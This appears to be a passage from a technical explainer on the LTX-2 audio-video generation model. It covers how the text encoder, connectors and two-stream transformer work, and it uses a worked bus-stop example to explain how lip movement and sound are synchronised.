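A conventional speech synthesizer converts text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, then works out how long each should last and generates a spectrogram to match. LTX-2 has no separate component for any of these steps. Instead, its audio tokens draw on the audio context through cross-attention in each of the 48 blocks in the audio half of the transformer. An audio token partway through the sentence can give a high weight to "bus", and one a few tokens later to "has".

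The audio half learned to spread words over time from clips whose captions contain exact transcripts and identify the speaker, language and accent. It has no fixed schedule for when each word is spoken. HaCohen and colleagues also describe no special handling of quotation marks, so the model presumably learned from the same captions which words to speak and which to treat as description.

The prompt conveys accent and tone in the same way. After the connector, the features for "bus" can also contain information from "Irish" and "tired", so an audio token that uses those features also receives information about how to say the word. The training captions avoid interpreting emotions, so "speaks slowly in a low voice" may be closer to their wording than "in a tired voice". A prompt describes only a type of voice, so the same prompt with different starting noise will produce a different woman.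 The guidance settings during denoising also affect how strongly the text influences the result.

The video half receives the quoted line through its own connector, so it can form the mouth movements for "bus" from the text as well as the sound.

Gemma 3 is multilingual, but the audio half can pronounce only what it learned from audio in training. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* lists nine languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. HaCohen and colleagues warn that speech may be less accurate in languages and dialects rare in the training data, which could include the Irish accent in the example.

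HaCohen and colleagues say that their text pipeline made pronunciation significantly more accurate and helped the model follow complex prompts. It makes sense that a model needs precise text features to pronounce words correctly. However, they publish no ablation, a test that removes one part and measures the difference, so how much each part contributes is unknown. The improvement could come mainly from Gemma, the use of all its layers, the connectors, the thinking tokens, or the detailed transcripts in the training captions.

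### Automatic prompt enhancement

Lightricks trained LTX-2 on long, literal captions, but many users type one short sentence. In its code repository, the company advises them to write a single paragraph of up to 200 words that starts with the main action, describes events in order, and covers appearance, camera angle and lighting.

Users can also have a language model do this. With prompt enhancement turned on, Gemma 3 receives the short prompt and standing instructions, then writes a longer version that replaces the original in the text pipeline. Here Gemma does generate text, one token at a time. According to the Diffusers documentation, enhancement is optional in LTX-2 and can improve quality because the model is sensitive to prompt style.

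During enhancement, the rewriting model may change dialogue in quotation marks, and LTX-2 will then generate speech from the changed words. In its documentation for LTX-2.5, LTX recommends turning enhancement off to keep the exact wording.

### Changes in LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5

LTX-2.3 kept Gemma 3 but enlarged the connectors from two layers to eight. It also replaced the shared matrix $W$ with separate projections for video and audio, according to the code for running the model in vLLM, an open-source project. In LTX-2, one list of 3,840 numbers has to hold all the information about a word that is used for either video or audio. In LTX-2.3, the audio projection can select whatever helps with speech directly from Gemma's features, without taking up space in the video projection's output.

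The same code shows two smaller changes in LTX-2.3. The model normalizes each token's features separately, so adding a sentence to the end of a prompt no longer changes the scaling of every earlier word. It also adjusts the text conditioning according to the noise level, which could let the transformer use the prompt differently when setting the layout than when adding detail.

LTX-2.5 replaced Gemma 3 with a version of Gemma 4 12B that Lightricks trained further. The original Gemma 4 12B accepts images and sound as well as text. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that small projections feed pieces of an image or a recording straight into the language model, without separate encoders. Gemma 4 12B's text features might therefore reflect what things look and sound like better than Gemma 3's do, although no published test of LTX-2.5 measures this.

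Lightricks also stopped freezing the encoder. It trained the encoder and the video model together, according to a reply written on the company's behalf in *Regarding the LTX Gemma API Text Encode node*, a discussion on the model's download page. In *Is the Gemma4‑12B text encoder just the standard model*, makisekurisu-jp asked whether the ordinary Gemma 4 could replace it, and the answer was no. The transformer has learned to use the features of one particular encoder and works less well with those from another version.

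A user's complaint in the first of these discussions suggests that a mismatch can keep speech from following the prompt. Lightricks offers an online service that encodes prompts for people whose graphics cards have too little memory for Gemma, but when LTX-2.5 launched, the service did not yet support the new encoder. The user reported that clips made through the service did not follow the requested spoken text, and that the problem disappeared with a local copy of Gemma. This is a single report without measurements, but it fits the explanation.

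Lightricks says the new encoder keeps track of several characters, actions and camera moves in a long prompt, where earlier versions dropped details. In *Gemma 4*, another discussion on the download page, one user blamed the encoder for characters changing appearance during a clip. Another argued that training the encoder further spoils the final tuning its original developers gave it, and that a larger encoder would hold more precise knowledge of the world. Neither user tested the encoder separately from the other changes in LTX-2.5.

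The further training also made the encoder unsuitable for rewriting prompts, so LTX-2.5 uses a second, unmodified model, Gemma 4 E2B, for this step, called prompt enhancement. Gemma 4 E2B needs 4.6 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, compared with 24 for the 12B model. The Diffusers documentation strongly recommends prompt enhancement for LTX-2.5, but a user reported in *Prompt Enhancement Produces Unrelated Generations in LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Workflow* that it led to clips unrelated to the prompt.

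In LTX-2, the user sets the length of a clip, and the woman has to fit her sentence into it. LTX-2.5 has an optional network with about 1.9 million parameters that estimates a suitable length from the connectors' output, the video and audio text contexts. The code change that added LTX-2.5 to Diffusers reports one test prompt, for which the network estimated 12.9 seconds from the video context alone, 2.7 seconds from the audio context alone and 3.5 seconds from both. This is only one prompt, but the gap suggests that the two connectors draw quite different information from the same text.

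## The transformer with a large video stream and a small audio stream

Once both text contexts are ready, the program can start removing noise. At every step, the transformer predicts a velocity for each video and audio token of the five-second bus-stop clip.

HaCohen and colleagues divide this work between two parallel networks, the video stream and the audio stream. Each stream has its own weights and 48 layers, called blocks. The streams differ in width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network.

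| | Video stream | Audio stream |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 48 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Attention heads | 32, with 128 numbers each | 32, with 64 numbers each |
| Position of a token | width, height and time | time |
| Tokens in the bus-stop clip | 6,144 | about 126 |

Each video or audio token comes from its VAE as 128 numbers. A learned matrix expands the token to the width of its stream, and after the last block another matrix reduces it to 128 numbers, which are the predicted velocity.

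### Four operations in each block

The two streams go through the blocks side by side. In each block, both carry out the same four operations in the same order.

1. In self-attention, the tokens of a stream exchange information with each other. Every video token can draw on every other video token in the clip, so each head compares about 38 million pairs. Each audio head compares only about 16,000.

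2. In text cross-attention, the tokens draw on the text context for their stream. Video tokens can pick up "bus stop" here, and audio tokens can pick up the words of the spoken line.

3. In audio-video cross-attention, video tokens draw on audio tokens and audio tokens draw on video tokens. No other operation carries the content of one stream into the other.

4. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the token's list to four times its length, applies a function called GELU, which lets positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones, and shrinks the list back. The attention operations gather information from elsewhere, and this step works on what they have gathered.

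Each block adds the results of these four operations to the token's existing list of numbers rather than replacing it. After 48 blocks, the list is the sum of the original input and 192 results.

The third operation is simple to arrange because both streams have the same number of blocks. In block 20, audio and video tokens attend to each other after both have passed through 19 blocks. With only 24 audio blocks, the designers would have had to choose which video blocks to pair with each one.

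### Normalization and the noise level

A sum of 192 contributions can grow very large, and large values make training unstable. Before each operation, the block therefore rescales the token with root mean square normalization (RMSNorm):

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of $n$ numbers, and $\epsilon$ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. The lists (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), because normalization keeps the proportions between the numbers but removes their overall size. LTX-2 also normalizes queries and keys before comparing them, so that a few very large queries or keys cannot dominate the attention weights.

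RMSNorm treats a token the same way at every noise level, although the job changes a good deal. At noise level 0.95 the video stream has to decide roughly where the shelter stands, and at 0.05 it has to sharpen the texture of wet concrete. Adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN) lets one set of weights do both:

$$y = \big(1+\gamma(\sigma)\big) \odot \text{RMSNorm}(x) + \beta(\sigma)$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha(\sigma) \odot f(y)$$

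In these equations, $f$ is the operation, such as self-attention, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $\alpha$ all depend on the noise level $\sigma$. Suppose one normalized number is 0.8, its scale is 0.5 and its shift is −0.2. The operation then receives (1 + 0.5) × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.0. If it returns 0.6 and the gate is 0.5, the token's number grows by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the gate were zero, the operation would leave that number unchanged at that noise level.

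According to the block diagram Lightricks publishes with its core code, self-attention and the feed-forward network use AdaLN, while text cross-attention uses only RMSNorm. Audio-video cross-attention uses a more elaborate form of AdaLN that depends on both streams.

In the video stream, two operations each use a scale, a shift and a gate, for a total of six lists of 4,096 numbers. A small network computes all six from the noise level once per step, and each block adds its own learned offsets before using them. This arrangement comes from the image generator PixArt-α and saves memory because the blocks share one network. The network's last layer alone has 6 × 4,096², or about 100 million, weights, so separate copies for all 48 blocks would have required about 4.8 billion.

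The code can also give each token its own noise level. If the user starts the clip from a photograph of the bus stop, the photograph's tokens can have noise level 0 while the rest have 0.75. AdaLN then scales the two groups differently within the same step.

### How tokens get their positions

Attention by itself has no sense of order. If the program shuffled the audio tokens, each would still receive the same weighted average as before, and nothing would make "last" come before "bus". LTX-2 supplies the order with rotary positional embedding (RoPE), which groups the numbers in every query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

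$$R(p\,\omega)\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos p\omega & -\sin p\omega \\ \sin p\omega & \cos p\omega \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $(a, b)$ is one pair, $p$ is the position and $\omega$ is the speed of rotation for that pair. When attention compares a query $q$ at position $p$ with a key $k$ at position $p'$, the two rotations partly cancel:

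$$\big(R(p\,\omega)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(p'\omega)\,k\big) = q \cdot R\big((p'-p)\,\omega\big)\,k$$

The result depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the clip. If a pair turns 90 degrees per second and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, their score is 1 for tokens at the same moment, 0 for tokens one second apart and −1 for tokens two seconds apart, anywhere in the clip. At four seconds, the pair has turned a full circle and the score is 1 again, so one pair is not enough to distinguish a four-second gap from no gap. RoPE therefore uses many pairs that turn at different speeds. In LTX-2, the fastest pairs turn about 10,000 times as fast as the slowest, and the code computes the angles in double precision to limit rounding errors.

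An audio token has a position only in time, so all its pairs rotate with time. In the video stream, some pairs rotate with time, some with height and some with width. Two tokens for the woman's mouth, one second apart, have different rotations only in their time pairs, while tokens for her mouth and her umbrella in the same frames have different rotations only in their height and width pairs.

The program measures time in seconds and horizontal and vertical position in pixels. If the same 121 frames play at 50 frames a second instead of 24, the video tokens are closer together in time and their rotations differ less. This gives the transformer information about the frame rate, which it needs to make rain fall at a natural speed. Measuring time in seconds also puts the video and audio streams on the same time scale.

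### Counting the parameters

The widths are enough to estimate the size of each stream. For a stream of width $d$, self-attention has four matrices of $d \times d$ weights, for queries, keys, values and the output. Text cross-attention has four more of the same size. The feed-forward network has one matrix that expands $d$ numbers to $4d$ and one that reverses this, which makes $8d^2$ weights. Over 48 blocks the total is

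$$N = 48 \times (4d^2 + 4d^2 + 8d^2) = 768\,d^2$$

This gives 12.9 billion weights for $d = 4{,}096$ and 3.2 billion for $d = 2{,}048$, because halving the width divides the number of weights by four.

The same formula can be checked against the first LTX-Video. Hugging Face's documentation page *LTXVideoTransformer3DModel* lists that model's default settings as 28 layers and 32 heads with 64 numbers each. With 28 in place of 48, the formula gives 1.9 billion parameters, close to the advertised 2 billion. LTX-2's audio stream is as wide as that entire transformer and has 20 more blocks, so it is small only compared with LTX-2's video stream.

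The layers for audio-video cross-attention are still missing from the count. They have to connect tokens of 4,096 numbers with tokens of 2,048, and the released code does this at the narrower width, 2,048. When video tokens draw on audio, one matrix reduces the video tokens to queries, two turn the audio tokens into keys and values, and one expands the result back to the video width:

$$2 \times (4{,}096 \times 2{,}048) + 2 \times (2{,}048 \times 2{,}048) \approx 25.2 \text{ million}$$

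The opposite direction needs the same number of weights, so each direction adds 1.2 billion over the 48 blocks. The table lists each direction's weights under the stream that receives the information.

| Weights, in billions | Video stream | Audio stream | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Text cross-attention | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Feed-forward network | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
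| Without the joint layers | 12.9 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| Audio-video cross-attention | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| With the joint layers | 14.1 | 4.4 | 18.5 |

Some small projections and the networks that compute the AdaLN values add roughly another 0.35 billion parameters. That brings the transformer to about 18.9 billion, close to the advertised 19 billion.

The count may also explain why the LTX-2 paper gives two sets of sizes, with 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for audio in its abstract but 13 and 3 billion in its conclusion. The lower figures match the streams without the joint layers, and the higher ones roughly match the streams with them. The match is weaker for audio, which has 4.4 billion parameters with the joint layers, or about 4.5 billion if its share of the smaller networks is included.

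HaCohen and colleagues do not explain the difference, so this explanation is inferred from the released configuration. The paper's conclusion supports it, since the 13 billion parameters mentioned there belong to the pretrained video transformer, and a video-only model would have had no layers for exchanging information with audio. The conclusion may instead mistakenly describe an earlier version of the model.

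A separate release provides weak support. *Reference-Conditioned Multi-Speaker Audio Model*, an anonymous submission under peer review, presents an audio-only model built on the LTX-2 architecture. The model's files total about 8.5 gigabytes, including the audio VAE, the vocoder and a text projection. At the usual two bytes per weight, they hold about 4.25 billion weights, too few for a 5-billion-parameter audio stream but enough for one with 3.2 billion. The lower figure is expected, since an audio-only model doesn't need the joint layers. But the developers may have changed the architecture or stored the weights at a different precision.

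### Adding sound to a finished video, or video to finished sound

Using two interacting streams is one of several ways to produce a clip with sound. Many systems instead generate a silent video and then fit sound to it, or generate the sound first and then the video.

Such systems can synchronize audio and video well. *AV-Link* (2025) connects a video diffusion model and an audio diffusion model by adding blocks in which tokens from the same moment attend to each other. The weights of both original models stay frozen. To add sound to a video, the audio model uses the video model's internal activations, which contain information that the finished pixels don't show directly. AV-Link can also generate video for existing sound. It synchronized the two substantially better than systems that needed more compute, including the video-to-audio part of Meta's Movie Gen.

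In principle, a sequential pipeline can match a joint model. For a video $v$, a soundtrack $a$ and a prompt $c$, the joint distribution splits exactly in either order:

$$p(v, a \mid c) = p(v \mid c)\; p(a \mid v, c) = p(a \mid c)\; p(v \mid a, c)$$

HaCohen and colleagues' objection to such pipelines therefore holds only in practice, and it depends on what a silent-video model learns when trained to approximate $p(v \mid c)$.

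The prompt $c$ has to mean the same thing in both factors. Suppose a silent video model is trained on captions that mention a woman talking but omit her words. The model can learn to generate convincing mouth movements, but they may match any sentence. An audio model given this video and the line "The last bus has gone" must then either change the line or break the lip sync. Adding transcripts to the captions would remove this particular obstacle.

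Even with transcripts, the mouth has little effect on the video loss. Each latent frame of the bus-stop clip has 16 × 24 = 384 tokens, and the mouth may occupy three of them, less than 1% of what the loss measures. A video-only model can do well on the other 99% and still render the lip movement for the "b" in "bus" imprecisely. In joint training, the audio loss also adjusts the video stream's weights, because audio tokens use information from video tokens in every block. Training to reduce errors in the predicted speech can therefore make the video features around the mouth more useful for predicting sound.

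If the audio came first, the audio model would have to generate the sound of rain on the shelter before the video had established whether the roof is glass or metal, or how close the woman stands to the road. A detailed prompt could specify some of this in advance. Generating audio first makes more sense for speech, because the timing of the words largely determines how the lips move.

Lightricks' code repository also includes a pipeline that generates video for an existing audio file, so users can run LTX-2 in sequence. The pipeline keeps the audio fixed while the model approximates $p(v \mid a, c)$, the second factor of the sound-first chain $p(a \mid c)\,p(v \mid a, c)$.

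### Two equal streams

HaCohen and colleagues describe Ovi, another open joint model, as two streams of 5 billion parameters each, fine-tuned from a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2. Equal streams are easy to join because their tokens have the same width, and they leave ample capacity for speech. HaCohen and colleagues consider it wasteful to duplicate a video network for sound, because audio tokens are arranged only in time, with no neighbours above or beside them.

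If LTX-2's audio stream were as large as its video stream, each would have 12.9 billion parameters. Joint layers of full width would add 6.4 billion, for a total of 32.2 billion instead of 18.5 billion. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 64 gigabytes instead of 37, a considerable difference for people who run it on their own hardware.

The saving in computation is much smaller because the clip contains so few audio tokens. By a rough count, the audio stream's own layers account for less than 1% of the multiplications in one denoising step for the bus-stop clip. The joint layers account for about 10%, since each direction has to process all 6,144 video tokens. Two equal streams with full-width joint layers would increase the total by only about 13%.

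HaCohen and colleagues say LTX-2 is faster than Ovi because of its asymmetric design. By this count, the design can explain only a small part of any large difference in speed. Its main benefit is that the model needs less memory, but even the evidence for that is incomplete, because they do not report how speech quality changes with a wider or narrower audio stream.

### One stream for everything

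A model could also place all 6,270 tokens in one sequence and process them with the same weights. Self-attention would then connect the woman's mouth with her voice directly, without separate joint layers. At the width of LTX-2's video stream, such a transformer would have about 12.9 billion parameters and need roughly a tenth less computation per step than LTX-2, so saving computation is not a reason to choose two streams over one.

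The remaining arguments for separate streams are specialization and control. In a single stream, the same matrices would have to process the unrelated codes of the video and audio VAEs. Audio tokens would make up only 2% of the sequence and would compete with the video tokens for attention weight during self-attention. In LTX-2, an audio token first attends to other audio tokens and then, in a separate operation, to the video.

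The team also had a trained silent model to build on. Turning it into a single-stream model would have meant retraining its weights, which already produced good pictures, to handle sound as well. With a separate audio stream, the existing weights could still be used for the task they were trained on.

Separate streams are also easy to disconnect. Lightricks' core code can skip the audio-to-video or video-to-audio operation during generation, and LTX-2's guidance method relies on this. The code can also build a transformer with only one stream. A single-stream model could block attention between audio and video tokens, but both would still share the same weights.

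These are reasonable grounds for the design, but HaCohen and colleagues do not compare it with a single stream trained on the same data. A single stream might have learned to synchronize sound and picture just as well with fewer parameters.

### Changes in LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5

Lightricks kept the two streams and the 48 blocks in later versions. LTX-2.3 extended AdaLN to text cross-attention and added a gate to each attention head. The network computes a number $g$ for each head from the token it is updating, and multiplies the head's output by

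$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-g}}$$

which lies between 0 and 2. When $g$ is 0 the factor is 1 and the head works as before, so Lightricks could add the gates without disturbing a trained model. A token for a blank patch of wall can now turn down a head that contributes nothing useful to it. Without the gate, the attention weights have to add up to one, so the head always returns some average, even when no other token is relevant.

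LTX-2.5 has the same layout. *LTX 2.5 MLX Serve 4bit*, a compressed copy of the model, lists six attention modules and two feed-forward networks in each of the 48 blocks. That is three attention modules and one feed-forward network per stream, as in LTX-2. The transformer took up 38 gigabytes before compression, which at two bytes per weight is 19 billion parameters. This is hardly more than in LTX-2, although Lightricks gives the size of LTX-2.5 as 22 billion. Much of the other 3 billion is probably in the enlarged text connectors.

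## How the two streams keep sound and picture in time

Both streams receive the line "The last bus has gone" through their text contexts, but the prompt contains no timing. If the streams worked separately, the video stream could close the woman's lips for "bus" at 1.8 seconds while the audio stream placed the "b" at 2.3 seconds. Audio-video cross-attention, the third operation in each of the 48 blocks, lets each stream adjust to the other. In the bus-stop clip, each attention head compares 6,144 video tokens with about 126 audio tokens in each direction, for about 774,000 pairs, or 2% of the number in video self-attention.

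### One exchange between the streams

The steps below follow the copy of Lightricks' core code in Hugging Face's *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*. The copy dates from the time of LTX-2.3 but also contains the parts needed to run the 19-billion-parameter LTX-2. When information passes from audio to video, video tokens supply the queries and audio tokens supply the keys and values.

1. The block normalizes every token, then scales and shifts it with AdaLN. For a video token $v$ and an audio token $a$,

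$$v' = (1+\gamma_v)\odot\text{RMSNorm}(v)+\beta_v, \qquad a' = (1+\gamma_a)\odot\text{RMSNorm}(a)+\beta_a$$

2. Learned matrices bring both streams to a common width of 2,048 numbers:

$$q = W_Q\,v', \qquad k = W_K\,a', \qquad u = W_V\,a'$$

Here $q$ is the query, $k$ the key and $u$ the value. $W_Q$ shrinks the video token from 4,096 numbers to 2,048, which is already the width of an audio token. The block normalizes the queries and keys again and divides each list among 32 heads, with 64 numbers per head.

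3. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by time alone. For video token $i$ at time $t_i$ and audio token $j$ at time $t_j$, the score within one head is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\big(R(t_i)\,q_i\big)\cdot\big(R(t_j)\,k_j\big)}{\sqrt{64}}$$

4. Softmax turns the scores into weights over all the audio tokens, and the video token receives the weighted average of their values:

$$o_i = \sum_j \text{softmax}_j(s_{ij})\,u_j$$

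5. Another matrix expands the joined output of the heads to 4,096 numbers. A gate $\alpha_v$ multiplies the result before the block adds it to the token:

$$v_i^{\text{new}} = v_i + \alpha_v \odot W_O\,o_i$$

The video-to-audio direction uses the same five steps with the roles swapped, and has its own matrices, scales, shifts and gate. Both directions start from the tokens as they were before the exchange, so if the voice changes the mouth tokens in block 20, the audio stream can use the changed tokens from block 21 onwards.

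HaCohen and colleagues describe the first two steps in the opposite order, with projection before scaling. They describe the scaling as controlling how much information each stream passes to the other and how strongly it responds to what it receives. Either order can do this, although the two are not mathematically identical.

### What controls the gate

HaCohen and colleagues give two different accounts of what sets these scales, shifts and gates. In their overview of the transformer, one stream's scale and shift depend on the other stream's hidden states (the numbers that represent its tokens inside the network). In their detailed description of cross-attention, the scale and shift depend on the stream's own noise level, and the gate depends on the other stream's noise level. Lightricks repeats both accounts in the documentation of its core code.

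A gate based on hidden states could open when the woman starts to speak and close when she stops, but one based on the noise level has the same setting for every moment of the clip and every part of the picture, and changes only between denoising steps.

In the code on Hugging Face, a small network computes the gate from a single number, the other stream's noise level, rather than from hidden states, and each block adds its own learned offsets. The scales and shifts also depend on the other stream's noise level, which contradicts the detailed account in the LTX-2 paper. That account may describe an earlier version of the code.

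A bug in the Diffusers version of LTX-2.3 confirms the result for that model. The Hugging Face developer yiyi, in *[LTX-2.3] Fix cross-attn timestep, audio format, update parity-testing skill*, compared this version with Lightricks' own and traced a small remaining difference between their videos to cross-attention. Diffusers used the video stream's own noise levels, one for each of 2,304 tokens, while Lightricks' program used the audio's single noise level. After this correction and a few smaller ones, the two programs produced identical pixels and sound.

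When LTX-2 generates a clip from text alone, both latents normally have the same noise level at each step, so it makes no difference which stream's level the gate uses. The choice can matter when the clip starts from a photograph, because the photograph's tokens can be less noisy than the rest of the video. Cross-attention still applies the same scale and shift to every video token, based on the audio's noise level.

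The noise levels can also differ when the user supplies a finished soundtrack. If the program sets the sound's level to 0, the gate into the video stream stays the same at every step, however noisy the picture is. This makes sense because a clean recording is as reliable at the first step as at the last.

Dubbing could be harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a program keeps most of an existing video and regenerates only the woman's mouth to match a new language. The mouth tokens are then noisy and the others clean, but the gate into the audio stream depends on one noise level for the whole video. The gate cannot let through more information from clean tokens than from noisy ones, so any such difference has to come from the attention weights.

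The gate is a list of 4,096 multipliers for video, or 2,048 for audio. The code allows multipliers below 0 (closed) and above 1 (open). HaCohen and colleagues do not report which values the model learned, so it is unknown whether the streams exchange more information early or late in denoising.

In LTX-2.3, hidden states affect how much information passes between the streams, because the configuration on Hugging Face turns on gates for individual attention heads. A video token showing a mouth can therefore take in a different amount of sound than one showing a wall. But these gates depend on the hidden state of the token receiving the information, whereas the overview in the LTX-2 paper would require them to depend on the hidden states of the other stream.

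### Matching moments without matching places

A video token's rotation depends on its position in width, height and time during self-attention, but only on its position in time during cross-attention. All 384 tokens in one latent frame of the bus-stop clip therefore have the same rotation in cross-attention, whether they represent the woman's mouth, her umbrella or the wall of the shelter.

An audio token has no horizontal or vertical position. To keep the spatial rotations, Lightricks would have had to give every sound an invented position, such as the centre of the picture. The match between the sound of an engine and the image of a bus would then have depended on the bus's distance from the centre, which has nothing to do with the sound.

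Without spatial coordinates, position can help match an audio token to the right moment but not to the right place in the picture. Only the content of the video tokens can distinguish the mouth from the wall, so the model has to learn from its training clips that speech goes with moving lips and engine noise with vehicles. What it learns about lips on the left of the picture also applies to lips on the right. But when two people move their lips at the same moment, position cannot tell them apart because their tokens have identical rotations. This may contribute to LTX-2's tendency to give a line to the wrong character.

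Stereo sound has to match the picture in position as well as time. If a bus drives from left to right, the sound of its engine has to move between the channels, so the audio stream needs the bus's position on the screen. The rotation in cross-attention does not provide that position, so the video stream has to include it in the values it passes on, using what its own self-attention has gathered about the layout of the scene.

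Time-only RoPE makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the gap in time between them, and training determines which gaps score well. The code sets no limit on that gap, so a video token showing a mouth at two seconds can still attend to an audio token at four seconds. The mechanism is therefore less strict than HaCohen and colleagues imply when they write that it enforces a focus on synchronization.

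This freedom is useful because matching sounds and images do not always occur at the same time. A "b" begins with closed lips and little sound, and the louder burst comes when the lips open. A head can learn to give more weight to audio tokens slightly after the lips close. Thunder should also follow lightning by several seconds if the storm is far away.

The settings in the configuration on Hugging Face, combined with the rotation formula in the code, give the speed of each rotating pair. There are 1,024 pairs across the 32 heads, and pair $n$, counted from 0, turns by

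$$\omega_n = 9^\circ \times 10{,}000^{\,n/1023} \text{ per second}$$

The slowest pair makes half a turn in 20 seconds, and the fastest makes 250 turns in one second. Each head receives 32 neighbouring speeds. The pairs in the first head turn only 9 to 12 degrees a second, so their scores barely change from one syllable to the next. Those in the sixteenth head turn about twice a second, so their scores change noticeably within a fraction of a second. Different heads can therefore work at different time scales, with one tracking which sentence the woman is saying and another which consonant, although nobody has published an analysis of what each head learned.

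### The "b" of "bus" in seconds

At 24 frames a second, a video token covers 8 frames, or 0.333 seconds. An audio token covers 0.04 seconds. Each time step of the video therefore faces

$$\frac{8}{24} \times 25 \approx 8.3$$

audio tokens. The program places each token at the midpoint of the interval it covers, a setting recorded in another configuration file on Hugging Face.

Suppose the woman closes her lips for the "b" at 1.75 seconds and opens them at 1.83. The video tokens for this moment cover the interval from 1.71 to 2.04 seconds, and their midpoint is 1.875. Nine audio tokens have midpoints in that interval. The table shows how well four of them match the video token for two of the rotating pairs, if the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. A perfect match is 1 and the worst possible is −1.

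| Sound | Midpoint of audio token | Gap to video token | Match at 1 turn a second | Match at 4 turns a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of "last" | 1.71 s | −0.165 s | 0.51 | −0.54 |
| Lips closed | 1.79 s | −0.085 s | 0.86 | −0.54 |
| Burst of the "b" | 1.83 s | −0.045 s | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Vowel of "bus" | 1.91 s | 0.035 s | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The slower pair gives the last three sounds similar scores, so it can narrow the search to part of a word. The faster pair clearly separates the burst from the silence before it, but gives that silence the same score as the end of "last". Together, the two pairs distinguish all four sounds.

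Before training, these two pairs both score highest when the gap is zero, so they do not favour the burst. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can change that by turning the query or key in advance. A turn of 16 degrees in the slower pair and 65 in the faster one would move the best match to the audio token with the burst.

Finding the burst is only part of producing the lip movement. The video stream has only one set of mouth tokens for all eight frames, and the lips must close in the second frame, stay closed in the third and open in the fourth. The audio tokens can supply the burst's timing, which is 0.045 seconds before the middle of the block. The video stream has to convert this timing into a description of movement, and the video decoder has to draw it.

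### What "sub-frame precision" can mean

HaCohen and colleagues claim that cross-attention connects events in picture and sound with "sub-frame precision". The phrase could refer to a latent frame, which lasts a third of a second, or to a displayed frame, which lasts 0.042 seconds.

The claim is plausible for latent frames. RoPE uses real times in seconds, and its faster pairs can distinguish audio tokens within the same video time step. But RoPE attaches only one time to each token, so it cannot indicate whether the lips close in the second or the sixth of a video token's eight frames. That information has to be in the 128 numbers that the transformer produces for each token covering the mouth.

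How precisely the lips move therefore also depends on the video VAE. If the decoder fails to rebuild the two frames with closed lips, the viewer sees a mouth that stays slightly open, no matter how accurate the attention was.

In the displayed video, the claim can apply only to the sound. A frame that starts at 1.833 seconds stays on the screen until 1.875, so the viewer cannot see whether the lips opened at the beginning or the end of that interval. The model could suggest the timing with motion blur, but it cannot insert another frame. Sound has a finer scale because the audio decoder expands each token into four spectrogram frames, spaced 0.01 seconds apart. However, each spectrogram frame covers 0.064 seconds of sound, so a sudden noise is spread over several neighbouring frames.

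At a higher frame rate, each video token covers less time. At 50 frames a second, it covers 0.16 seconds and corresponds to only four audio tokens. Each token covering the mouth then has to represent less speech, and its eight frames show the movement at smaller intervals. HaCohen and colleagues publish no timing errors in milliseconds at either frame rate, so the claim of sub-frame precision rests on the design and on viewers' general impressions.

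### A door slam

When a door slams, much of the useful information goes from picture to sound. Suppose someone shuts the door of a parked car behind the woman at 3.3 seconds. The video tokens for the door cover 3.04 to 3.375 seconds, and the door first appears shut in the seventh of their eight frames. The noise should begin in the audio token that covers 3.29 to 3.33 seconds.

Eight audio tokens have midpoints in the same interval, and all of them may give high weights to the door tokens. Because RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, a door token has the same value for all eight. If every audio token turned this value into a slam, the audio would contain eight slams in a third of a second.

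The difference must come from the attention weights. One audio token has its midpoint at 3.11 seconds, 0.10 seconds before the middle of the video block, and another has its midpoint at 3.31 seconds, 0.10 seconds after it. Heads with different speeds respond differently to these gaps, so each audio token receives a different mixture from this block and its neighbours. The rest of the audio stream can combine that mixture with the information that the door shuts late in the block. Audio self-attention can then help produce one sharp beginning followed by a fading sound.

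The picture also influences what kind of slam the audio stream generates. The prompt may mention only "a door", but the video tokens can represent a car door, a heavy gate or a flimsy cupboard, each with its own sound. If the door is off screen, the audio stream has to take the kind of door and the timing of the slam from the prompt and the other sounds. Softmax still gives the video tokens attention weights that sum to one, even though they can't show when the door shuts.

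The design doesn't require the sound to follow the picture. For example, if the audio stream places a loud noise at 3.4 seconds while both latents are still noisy, the attention from audio to video can shift the moment a door closes to match.

### The published attention maps

HaCohen and colleagues publish maps of the attention weights in several generated clips. In one, attention follows a moving vehicle across the screen. In another, it shifts from one speaker to a second, then covers both when they talk together. During close-up speech, it concentrates on the lips. These maps are the best published evidence that the model learned to locate sounds on screen even though its cross-attention uses no spatial coordinates.

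Each map is an average of 32 × 48 = 1,536 sets of weights, one for each head in each block. The team also averaged the maps for attention from video to audio over the first third of the denoising steps, and those for attention from audio to video over the last third. The maps therefore don't show whether the picture still guides the sound near the end, or whether the sound already guides the picture at the start.

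An average over so many heads shows where the attention weight goes overall, but not how individual heads differ. A few heads may attend closely to the lips while the rest spread their weight over the whole picture. Or one group of heads may attend to faces and another to movement, so that only their average looks like a focus on moving lips.

The two kinds of map have to be read differently. When an audio token attends to the video, its weights add up to one across all the video tokens, so a bright mouth means that the mouth received more weight than the wall. In the other direction, each video token divides its weight among the audio tokens, so a bright mouth probably means that the mouth tokens concentrated their weight on the sound of that moment, while the wall tokens spread theirs more evenly. HaCohen and colleagues do not explain how they turned these weights into a picture.

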